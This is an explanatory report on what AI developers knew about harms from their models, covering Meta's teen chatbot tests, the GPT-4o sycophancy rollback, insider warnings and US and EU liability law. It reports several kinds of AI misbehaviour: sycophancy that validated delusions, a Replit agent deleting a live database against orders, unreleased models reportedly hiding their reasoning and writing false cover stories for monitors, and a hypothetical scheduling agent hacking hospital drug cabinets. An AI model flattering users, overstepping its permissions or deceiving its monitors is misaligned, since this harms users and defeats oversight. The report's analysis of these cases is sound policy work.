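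Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, described a case in which outsiders told a company about its product's failures. His group and Stanford Medicine had tested Meta's chatbot with accounts registered to 14-year-olds. Even when the messages contained obvious references to suicide, only about one conversation in five led to appropriate help. Torney said that after the group shared its findings, it heard only from Meta's crisis communications staff, and that the chatbot was still giving dangerous answers the night before the hearing. If his account is accurate, Meta could no longer say it was unaware of the problem, whatever it had known at launch.

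### Meta's internal documents

More documents became public on 26 January 2026 in a filing from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. A summary of a February 2024 meeting, described in a wire report carried by the Philippine radio station DZRH, records Mark Zuckerberg's view that Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and should let adults have racier conversations. The following month, two employees wrote in messages that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, warned colleagues that sexual conversations might become the main way teenagers used the chatbots, Storyboard18 reports.

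Meta replied that the attorney general had chosen documents selectively. Its spokesman said that even these documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. That counts in Zuckerberg's favour, and a court filing gives only one side's account. Still, the documents suggest that senior people at Meta had foreseen the problem by early 2024. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, about 22 months after the messages on parental controls, and said it was building such controls, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*.

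At the trial, an expert witness presented Meta's own test results. The news report *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* gives a failure rate of nearly 70% at protecting minors from sexual exploitation. Tests like this usually use difficult conversations, so the figure doesn't mean that 70% of children's chats went wrong. Its implications for Meta's honesty depend on whether Meta launched the version it had tested despite this clear warning, or held it back because of the results.

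### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented failure with a consumer product began on 24 April 2025, when it started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It endorsed people's doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

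OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It did not mention that anyone had objected beforehand. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a much fuller account.

OpenAI had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like being agreed with, so this probably rewarded flattery, and together with other changes it weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user feedback than to the expert testers, which it now calls the wrong decision.

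None of the automatic tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time and its rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not part of the release process.

Employees have since described the warnings as more specific. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI staff, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. In the version of the article that appeared as Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, three employees say that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in the new model. OpenAI says that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and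 style. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and which one is right affects whether OpenAI misjudged a vague unease or came close to knowing about the problem.

The two accounts also describe the appeal of the update differently. OpenAI refers to positive signals from users. Four employees told the Times that users were more likely to come back to the new version every day, which is good for business whether or not the user benefits.

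The trial with users was also poorly suited to finding serious harm. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 users would include 0.7 such people on average, and would have about an even chance of including none. A larger trial would include some, but other users' ratings would far outnumber theirs, and a person whose delusions the model is confirming may well press thumbs-up.

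Before release, OpenAI knew that some of its experts were uneasy, and perhaps knew why. It could have measured sycophancy then but did not, and it learned how bad the problem was after people started using the model. The company deserves credit for publishing the second account within a week of the rollback, because outsiders would otherwise have found it very hard to work out what had happened.

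### Users in distress

OpenAI had received warnings about vulnerable users before the update. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (The Star, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. The Decoder reports that restoring an earlier version in April did not fully solve the problem, because that version was also somewhat sycophantic.

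In October OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of distress, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025). Of weekly users, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% (with some overlap) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Based on about 800 million weekly users, The Decoder puts these groups at about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people.

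OpenAI warns that such estimates are easily skewed, because software that searches for something rare also picks up false alarms. Suppose the software catches 80% of the users who really show signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the rest. If the true rate were only 0.025% of users, or about 200,000 people, it would flag 0.07%. The estimates also can't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since a product with 800 million users will have many users who were already ill.

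More importantly, the figures don't show how often answers are unsatisfactory. OpenAI says its October update cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers about mental health by 65% in real use, but that could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. If one in 100 of the people who wrote about suicide received a harmful answer, that would be 12,000 people a week. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these figures whether the real number is larger or smaller.

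OpenAI does give absolute scores for a set of deliberately difficult conversations. In those about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 27% of the time and the October version 92%. OpenAI wrote and marked this test itself. Clinicians found a smaller improvement when they compared the October version with the older GPT-4o. They judged that it gave 39% fewer undesirable answers, but they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

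Even so, a rise from 27% to 92% within about two months supports Matthew Raine, who told the senators he didn't believe OpenAI was unable to fix such problems. He pointed out that ChatGPT managed to avoid some political topics. Raine's 16-year-old son Adam killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests only in October. It had long tested for suicide and self-harm, but it later acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, where people in trouble are likely to need them.

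The Raine family's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. A flag doesn't prove that anyone at the company knew about the messages, but OpenAI had decided in advance what would happen when its software detected a user in danger, and it was responsible for that decision.

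### What insiders say

Documents from lawsuits show what companies knew years ago. Employees can say what they know now, but their evidence is harder to check.

In September 2024 four former insiders testified before Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI, accused the company of keeping quiet about known security weaknesses that, for long periods, would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He knew this first-hand, and customers could not have known it. He also said that nobody knew how to make sure that a system as capable as people would be safe.

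Helen Toner, another witness and a former OpenAI board member, had said earlier that year that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Asking what "the company" knew can therefore be misleading, since its engineers may know things its directors don't. Former staff also had reason to keep quiet, because until May 2024 OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman apologised and said the company had never carried out the threat.

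Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research on model training there and at OpenAI. He said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Two Anthropic team leaders backed much of what he said under their own names. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that more senior people tend to be more worried.

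Coxon was accusing executives of hiding their beliefs, not test results. The charge is also weaker than it first appears, because the belief was hardly secret. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of catastrophe from losing control of advanced AI, according to Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus for investors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. Hubinger's and Geoffrey Hinton's estimates are about future systems, not the abilities of existing ones.

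The most serious recent claims come from anonymous sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said unreleased models were far more powerful than anything on sale, and the companies had found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

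The two dozen sources may not be independent of one another. A person can be familiar with a debate because she tested the model or because she heard about it in a meeting, and several people may have heard about the same test. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

There is good public evidence that the unreleased models are stronger. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that a mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, and that the communities behind Lean, a program that checks proofs, said they had verified the result. The claim about control also fits what OpenAI has published, including that it is less able to monitor Astra and that it decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The claim about cover stories is new and specific,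 and no public document confirms it for these models. The fear that executives will put profit first is a prediction, which sources inside the companies may be well placed to make but cannot prove.

Neither company denied the report's main claims. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), OpenAI had also written on 18 November that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may hold models back even when that costs it money. These answers are consistent with the sources being right about the problem but wrong about the executives.

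Representative Casar said the public should hear from these employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. He is right that sworn testimony would be far stronger evidence, especially if it identified the model, the test and the date. Outside experts could then ask the company for the records of that test.

### What outsiders can see

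Without a leak or a lawsuit, outsiders depend on what companies publish. Three groups of researchers have tried to measure this.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about topics such as training data, computing power, risks and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. Part of the fall may come from new questions and newly scored companies. IBM scored 95, so a high score is possible, although it sells mostly to businesses and was not competing to build the most powerful models.

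The AI Safety Index comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. In its Winter 2025 edition, eight independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The grades cover safety practices as well as disclosure.

| Company | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | Safety Index, Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
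| Anthropic | 46 | C+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the Safety Index) | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D |
| Meta | 31 | D |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− |
| xAI | 14 | D |

A low transparency score can mean that a company is withholding information or that it never collected it, and the index can't distinguish between the two. Developers know how much computing power they used to train a model, so if they don't publish the figure, they are withholding it. But they also score badly on disclosing the effects of their models in use, which they may never have studied.

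The indexes also don't measure whether the published information is what people most need. OpenAI scored 35 even though its system cards are long and sometimes embarrassing, and a company could earn points for describing its training data without disclosing a dangerous test result.

Agents are the least transparent. The 2025 AI Agent Index, published by an international group of researchers in February 2026, collected 45 kinds of information about each of 30 widely used agents. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 agents that could work most independently, only four came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself. All three indexes cover the period before the break-ins of summer 2026. Companies have published a great deal since then, though sometimes late and under pressure.

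### Products built on someone else's model

Most of the agents in that index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, including many from companies that didn't train any of these models. Those companies can truthfully say they don't know things that the model's developer knows.

OpenAI's April 2025 update shows how much companies that build on another firm's model may miss. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance, and it later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. A company that sells a tutoring program built on another firm's model would have no way to learn that testers had doubts, as OpenAI's did. It can partly protect itself by staying on a fixed version of the model and running its own tests before switching.

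But a product developer can't blame everything on its supplier. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit, which relied on other companies' models, deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating live databases from the ones its agent used for development. Replit knew that it had given the agent access to the database, though it may not have known how likely the model was to ignore an instruction. Keeping test systems apart from live ones was standard practice long before language models.

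Information can also fail to reach the model developer. If the same behaviour shows up once in each of 100 products built on a model, each product developer could take it for a freak accident, but the model developer would recognise a pattern if they all reported it.

### How both accusations can be true

A company can conceal what it knows about a product without knowing everything the product will do. Meta knew what its guidelines allowed its chatbots to say to children, but it could not have listed everything they would actually say. OpenAI knew that its testers had doubts about the April update, but according to the Times it "did not see the scale" of the disturbing conversations.

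The same is true of frontier models. Altman said in September 2026 that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" (Axios, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026) reports that every leading developer now has a team trying to work out what its own models are doing. The companies wouldn't need these teams if they secretly understood their models fully. But a company learns of its team's findings before the public does, so a company that studies its models more could also conceal more.

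Companies are probably more willing to publish news that helps them. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, it announced that the model had found thousands of unfixed flaws in common software, Semafor reports in *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026). Such a warning helps defenders, and it also advertises the model. Disclosing that a chatbot told a teenager to hide his distress from his parents doesn't attract customers. Companies therefore probably disclose impressive capabilities more readily than harmful propensities or harm to users. The record mostly fits this, though OpenAI's warnings about monitoring Astra are a notable exception.

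Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers have an incentive not to look for dangerous skills, and this seems to apply to harm to users too. OpenAI's release tests for the April update didn't measure sycophancy, so the company had no sycophancy score to withhold. A law that required companies to publish bad results but not to run the tests would give them another reason not to look.

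## What the law requires developers to know

Laws differ in how they treat a developer that did not know what its product could do. Some require the developer to test its model, so failing to find out is itself a violation. Others punish a developer only if it knew of the danger. Still others make the developer pay for the damage regardless of what it knew.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule operations. The agent finds that the drug supply is causing delays, works out the undocumented commands that control the hospital's drug cabinets, and rewrites their software. The cabinets lock for two days, two patients die and the hospital loses $40 million. The developer had tested whether its model could break into browsers and operating systems, but never whether it could take over medical equipment.

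The consequences for a developer depend on which rules apply, and many of those rules are still proposals. Congress had passed none of the federal bills below by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Position of a developer that did not know |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; fines for developers of the largest models possible since August 2026 | Can be fined for inadequate testing |
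| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Can be fined for breaking its own published plan |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Must also have outside audits |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 | Must let the government test its models |
| Frontier Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Must assess its models; the largest developers also need outside verifiers |
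| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in October 2026 | Liable if it had reason to know |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Liable unless nobody could have known |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Must be able to shut its models down |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Announced in September 2026 | May not build superintelligent AI |
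| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | No legal penalty |

### Duties to find out

The European Union's AI Act sets the clearest duty to test. The duty applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses one. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

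In the hospital case, the Commission would have to show that a state-of-the-art evaluation would have covered equipment like the drug cabinets, but not that the developer knew about them. The developer could reply that it had tested hacking in general by the best available methods, and it might win. Even if it lost, the patients' families would not receive the fine.

California's SB 53 gives companies more discretion over how they test their models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing whether their models have dangerous capabilities, follow it, and summarise the results when they release a new model. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law does not specify which tests to run or what scores should cause concern, so a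 company can reduce its obligations by promising less in its plan.

The law also focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Two deaths and $40 million in damage are far below those thresholds, so SB 53 probably would not have required the developer to look for the ability that caused them. The developer might still have to report the incident within 15 days, because the law separately covers loss of control that causes death.

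New York amended its RAISE Act to resemble California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the country's first law to require third-party safety auditors. California followed on 9 September 2026 with rules for how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*.

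The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would create a federal testing programme, run by the Department of Energy, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its examiners would have to be at least as good at defeating safeguards as the attackers the department expects. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and weights on request. A company that refused, or released a model without taking part, would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day.

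The bill does not require a model to pass a test before release, although its supporters often describe it as a test before deployment. The department would give the developer a report on the risks, and a developer that had cooperated could release the model anyway. The bill would add to what the company and the government know without giving the department the power to block a release. In the hospital case, it would help only if the examiners thought to test medical equipment and the developer then acted on the report.

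Companies would have to take part once they take steps to start training a model, so the requirement would cover internal models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* in mid-September that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require large developers to assess whether each of their models has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and to use the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. An outside auditor would check every year whether the company was following its own plan.

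A stricter regime would cover developers that had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire a government-licensed body (an independent verification organisation) to judge whether its plan and safeguards were good enough. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. Ignoring such an order could cost $10 million a day.

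The bill uses nearly the same definition of catastrophe as California, including the word "foreseeable". That word could matter a great deal for abilities nobody has tested, because a developer might argue that it could not foresee a risk from an ability it didn't know about. If accepted, that argument would restore ignorance as an excuse, which the law is meant to remove. A regulator could answer that harm from hacking is foreseeable even if its exact form isn't.

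If the Frontier Act passed, it would also stop states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws by executive order, and some Democrats have introduced a bill to reverse that order, according to the Office of Sen. Chris Murphy's *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump’s State AI Law Moratorium*.

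### Crimes that depend on knowledge

Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, 40 years ago with human hackers in mind. The *Los Angeles Times* article "AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?" (2026) reports that the law repeatedly refers to things people do "knowingly" or "intentionally". Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company that made it, but Michael Zweiback, another former prosecutor, thought the department had laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly.

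The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. Under that approach, nobody would prosecute the developer in the hospital case, because it wanted to sell scheduling software.

Senator Hawley wants to change this. In late September he said prosecutors should be able to charge companies that know their agents can commit crimes but fail to build reasonable safeguards, MeriTalk reports. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which he and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, seems to go further. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they "knew, or had reason to know" of an agent's hacking capabilities and failed to install reasonable safeguards. Businesses would also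 be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Murphy said company heads could go to prison.

The words "had reason to know" mean that prosecutors wouldn't have to prove actual knowledge. If they did, the hospital's developer could defend itself with its test records, which contain nothing about drug cabinets. As written, prosecutors could argue that any company whose model breaks into operating systems has reason to suspect it can break into medical equipment. Much would also depend on whether courts read "hacking capabilities" as hacking in general or the particular kind that did the damage.

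Two lawsuits against OpenAI may show how far existing law reaches. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, seeking an injunction to stop the company from developing new models without safety measures that a third party has approved. Congress has not enacted such a requirement.

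### The reward for not looking

A rule that punishes developers only for dangers they know about can make it cheaper for them not to look. Suppose, using invented figures, that a test costs $2 million and has a 5% chance of revealing a dangerous ability. If it does, safeguards costing another $20 million will remove the danger. Without safeguards, the ability has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The example assumes that the test always finds the ability if it is there.

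The expected cost of testing, in millions of dollars, is 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 3. If the developer is liable only for dangers it knew about, not testing costs it nothing, so a company that cared only about money would skip the test. The public's expected loss would then be 0.05 × 0.10 × 1,000, or $5 million. If the developer has to pay for all the damage whether or not it knew of the danger, it bears that expected loss itself, and testing is cheaper.

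A duty to test works more directly. A fine of $1 million a day for skipping the test would exceed the $3 million by the fourth day, even if the model never hurt anyone. The duty would also remove an unfairness to candid companies. OpenAI has published a long account of GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills, which a prosecutor could use to prove that the company knew about them. A prosecutor would have no such account from a developer that never tested for those skills.

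Real companies have other reasons to test, such as protecting their reputation and wanting to sell a model that works. American law also limits how far someone can benefit from avoiding the truth. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The Supreme Court set out those two requirements in 2011. An executive who cancelled a test because she expected a bad result would meet them, but one who never thought of the test probably would not.

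A developer who doesn't test her product can also be liable for negligence. The victim generally has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused a legally recognised injury (Keith 2026, *Panel*). What the company knew matters less than what a careful company would have found out. Under one well-known American formula, from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. In the example, testing and any safeguards cost $3 million and prevent an expected loss of $5 million, so it would be careless not to test.

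A negligent company also usually can't escape liability just because it failed to foresee exactly how the damage would happen. If the hospital's developer knew its agent could hack, and should have expected it to damage hospital computers, a court might still hold the developer liable even if nobody had thought of drug cabinets. After the break-ins of summer 2026, developers will find it harder to argue that such damage was unforeseeable.

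But the victim has to prove all this, and the evidence is in the developer's files. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues in its case for a model strict liability bill that requiring proof of negligence or a defect sets an "impossible burden" when the relevant choices are hidden inside a few laboratories. "Impossible" is too strong, since American courts can order companies to hand over documents, but a hospital would need money and experts to make sense of them. If victims won only half the time, the developer's expected loss in the example would fall to $2.5 million, and skipping the test would again be cheaper than running it.

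Some proposals would give developers even more legal protection for not knowing what their products can do. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded developers from lawsuits over very large disasters if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a risk, so a developer that had merely been careless about testing could have kept its protection. The Los Angeles Times reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he opposes giving AI companies a "liability exemption".

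### Paying without being at fault

Under strict liability, people can be liable for harm however careful they were. The usual examples are activities that remain dangerous even when people take care. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, where debris may land somewhere unexpected despite every precaution. Jack Nelson, chief information security officer of the software company Ivanti, said in an Associated Press article republished by the Los Angeles Times that someone who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does. American law is traditionally stricter, making the owner of a tiger that escapes and hurts someone liable even if the lock was good.

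Courts might not accept the comparison without a new law. They usually reserve this kind of liability for uncommon activities that remain dangerous even with reasonable care. Millions of people use AI agents harmlessly, and Narayanan and Kapoor think known precautions would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If they are right, negligence suits such cases better.

Congress could settle the matter by imposing strict liability for only the worst harms. In a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, Arnold proposed it for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The American government counts health care as critical infrastructure, so the developer in the hospital case would probably have to pay the hospital and the families, whether or not it had run the missing test.

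Product liability, which is also often called strict, is only partly so in the United States. For design flaws, many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which revives much of the argument over what the maker could have known. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to treat AI systems as products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) reports that it would make developers liable for harm caused by a failure to use reasonable care. That standard is much milder than Hawley's slogan that whoever breaks something pays for it. Some courts are already moving toward treating AI systems as products. Dickinson Wright notes that in 2025 a federal court in Florida let Megan Garcia's product liability claims against Character.AI go ahead.

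The EU has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, and gave member countries until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Injured people must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but they need not show that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. They can also presume a defect if one is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

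The maker has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This standard is demanding, and a company can't meet it just by showing that its model surprised it. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the same defence in the old directive. It held that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced available, provided it was accessible, regardless of what the company knew or what its industry usually did.

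To defend itself, the developer of the hospital's agent would have to show that nobody could have found the problem using the best methods then available. The defence would fail if a competent team could have connected the agent to a drug cabinet and seen it break in, even if the developer had never run that test.

The defence might succeed if the ability appeared only with a technique invented later, as happened with step-by-step prompting and GPT-3. Such cases will occur, because a test score shows only the least a model can do. But the directive also takes account of knowledge that emerges while the product remains under the maker's control, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers would have to keep testing it as methods improve. Member countries can also remove the defence for certain kinds of product, and Finland and Luxembourg never allowed it under the old directive.

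Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the patients' families could sue, but the hospital would have to sue under other law, such as contract or negligence, which may be difficult. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term can leave the hospital to bear its own losses, but it does not bind patients who never signed it.

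### Limits that apply whatever the developer knew

A government can also try to limit the damage without first finding out what a model can do. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to build the technical capacity to shut down, slow or suspend their powerful models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The trigger is a loss of control, which Carrier Management (2026) summarises as a risky action the developer did not intend. Companies could face a penalty of up to $20 million for each violation, Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports.

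In the hospital case, this might have shortened the two days if somebody had quickly traced the locked cabinets to the agent, but it could not have prevented the first lock. Shutting down the model everywhere would also disrupt every other hospital that relied on it, so officials would need to know how widely people used it and for what. The bill would help investigators afterwards by requiring companies to preserve records, including the model's weights, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

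Enforcing Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligent AI would require testing models, because a summary of the bill quoted by WLRN defines superintelligence partly as the ability to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Tests of whether a model had reached that point would have all the usual problems. The temporary pause in the same proposal depends less on measurement, because it would stop advanced development first and leave the rules for later. The hospital's scheduling agent would probably fall outside the ban, though a pause might have prevented the development of its model.

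No court can directly enforce the companies' own promises. On 29 September 2026, technology executives signed the "White House Accord on Superintelligence Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities" ("SI" is the Trump administration's new term for AI). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the accord lays out "layers of controls and audits" that companies should put in place, and that Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Blumenthal objected that companies could simply stop being morally bound, according to Krishnan.

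The accord may have one legal use. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so it might act against a company that falsely told customers it had carried out the audits. Nobody could use the accord to make the hospital's developer pay, or to punish it for leaving out a test that the accord did not mention.

### Cost, expertise and the limits of audits

Reason argued that Hawley's two September 2025 bills would set back American AI and the economy. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an industry complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" and demands for data in an earlier draft of the Frontier Act.

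The largest companies have a weak case that testing is too expensive. For a developer that spends $10 billion over three years, a $33 million testing programme would add about 1% to one year's spending. Smaller companies have more reason to worry about the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which applies regardless of revenue and covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system. That could include a start-up that adapts a model somebody else published. Delay could also cost more than the tests. The bill sets no deadline for the department to finish testing a model, and it does not make clear whether a developer that has handed everything over must wait for the results.

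Strict liability has drawbacks too. A company facing unlimited claims might withhold a useful medical agent, or might go bankrupt before paying the victims of a disaster. Experts on the panel that Keith covered discussed compulsory insurance, modelled on the American scheme for nuclear power. Insurers would find it hard to price because the technology changes quickly and many systems may share the same weakness, so one flaw in a popular model could lead to thousands of claims in a day.

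A more serious doubt is whether the government could do its part. The Frontier Act would give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to write three sets of rules on a subject the companies know far better than any official. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticizes how little the bill provides for that office. It also notes that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold for coverage but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the law would not cover those models until Congress changed it.

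The licensed verifiers partly address this. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that they would draw on the industry's own specialists while the Commerce Department set the standards. That is probably more realistic than expecting a government office to match every company's expertise. But specialists who come from AI companies may hope to return to them, and the companies would pay the verifiers' fees. Credit rating agencies had a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, and they gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. The bill includes rules on conflicts of interest meant to guard against this. A verifier could also lose its licence if the models it approved turned out not to be safe enough.

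Even if done honestly, the yearly audit under the Frontier Act would establish only whether a company had followed its own plan. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says companies that set their own standards are "grading their own homework" and compares independent verification to a crash test. Crash tests are easier to design than tests of AI, though, because engineers already know they are testing for collisions.

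In the hospital case, a compliance auditor could truthfully report that the developer had run every test in its plan. A verifier with wider powers might have asked why the plan left out medical equipment, but only if the verifier had independently thought of medical equipment.
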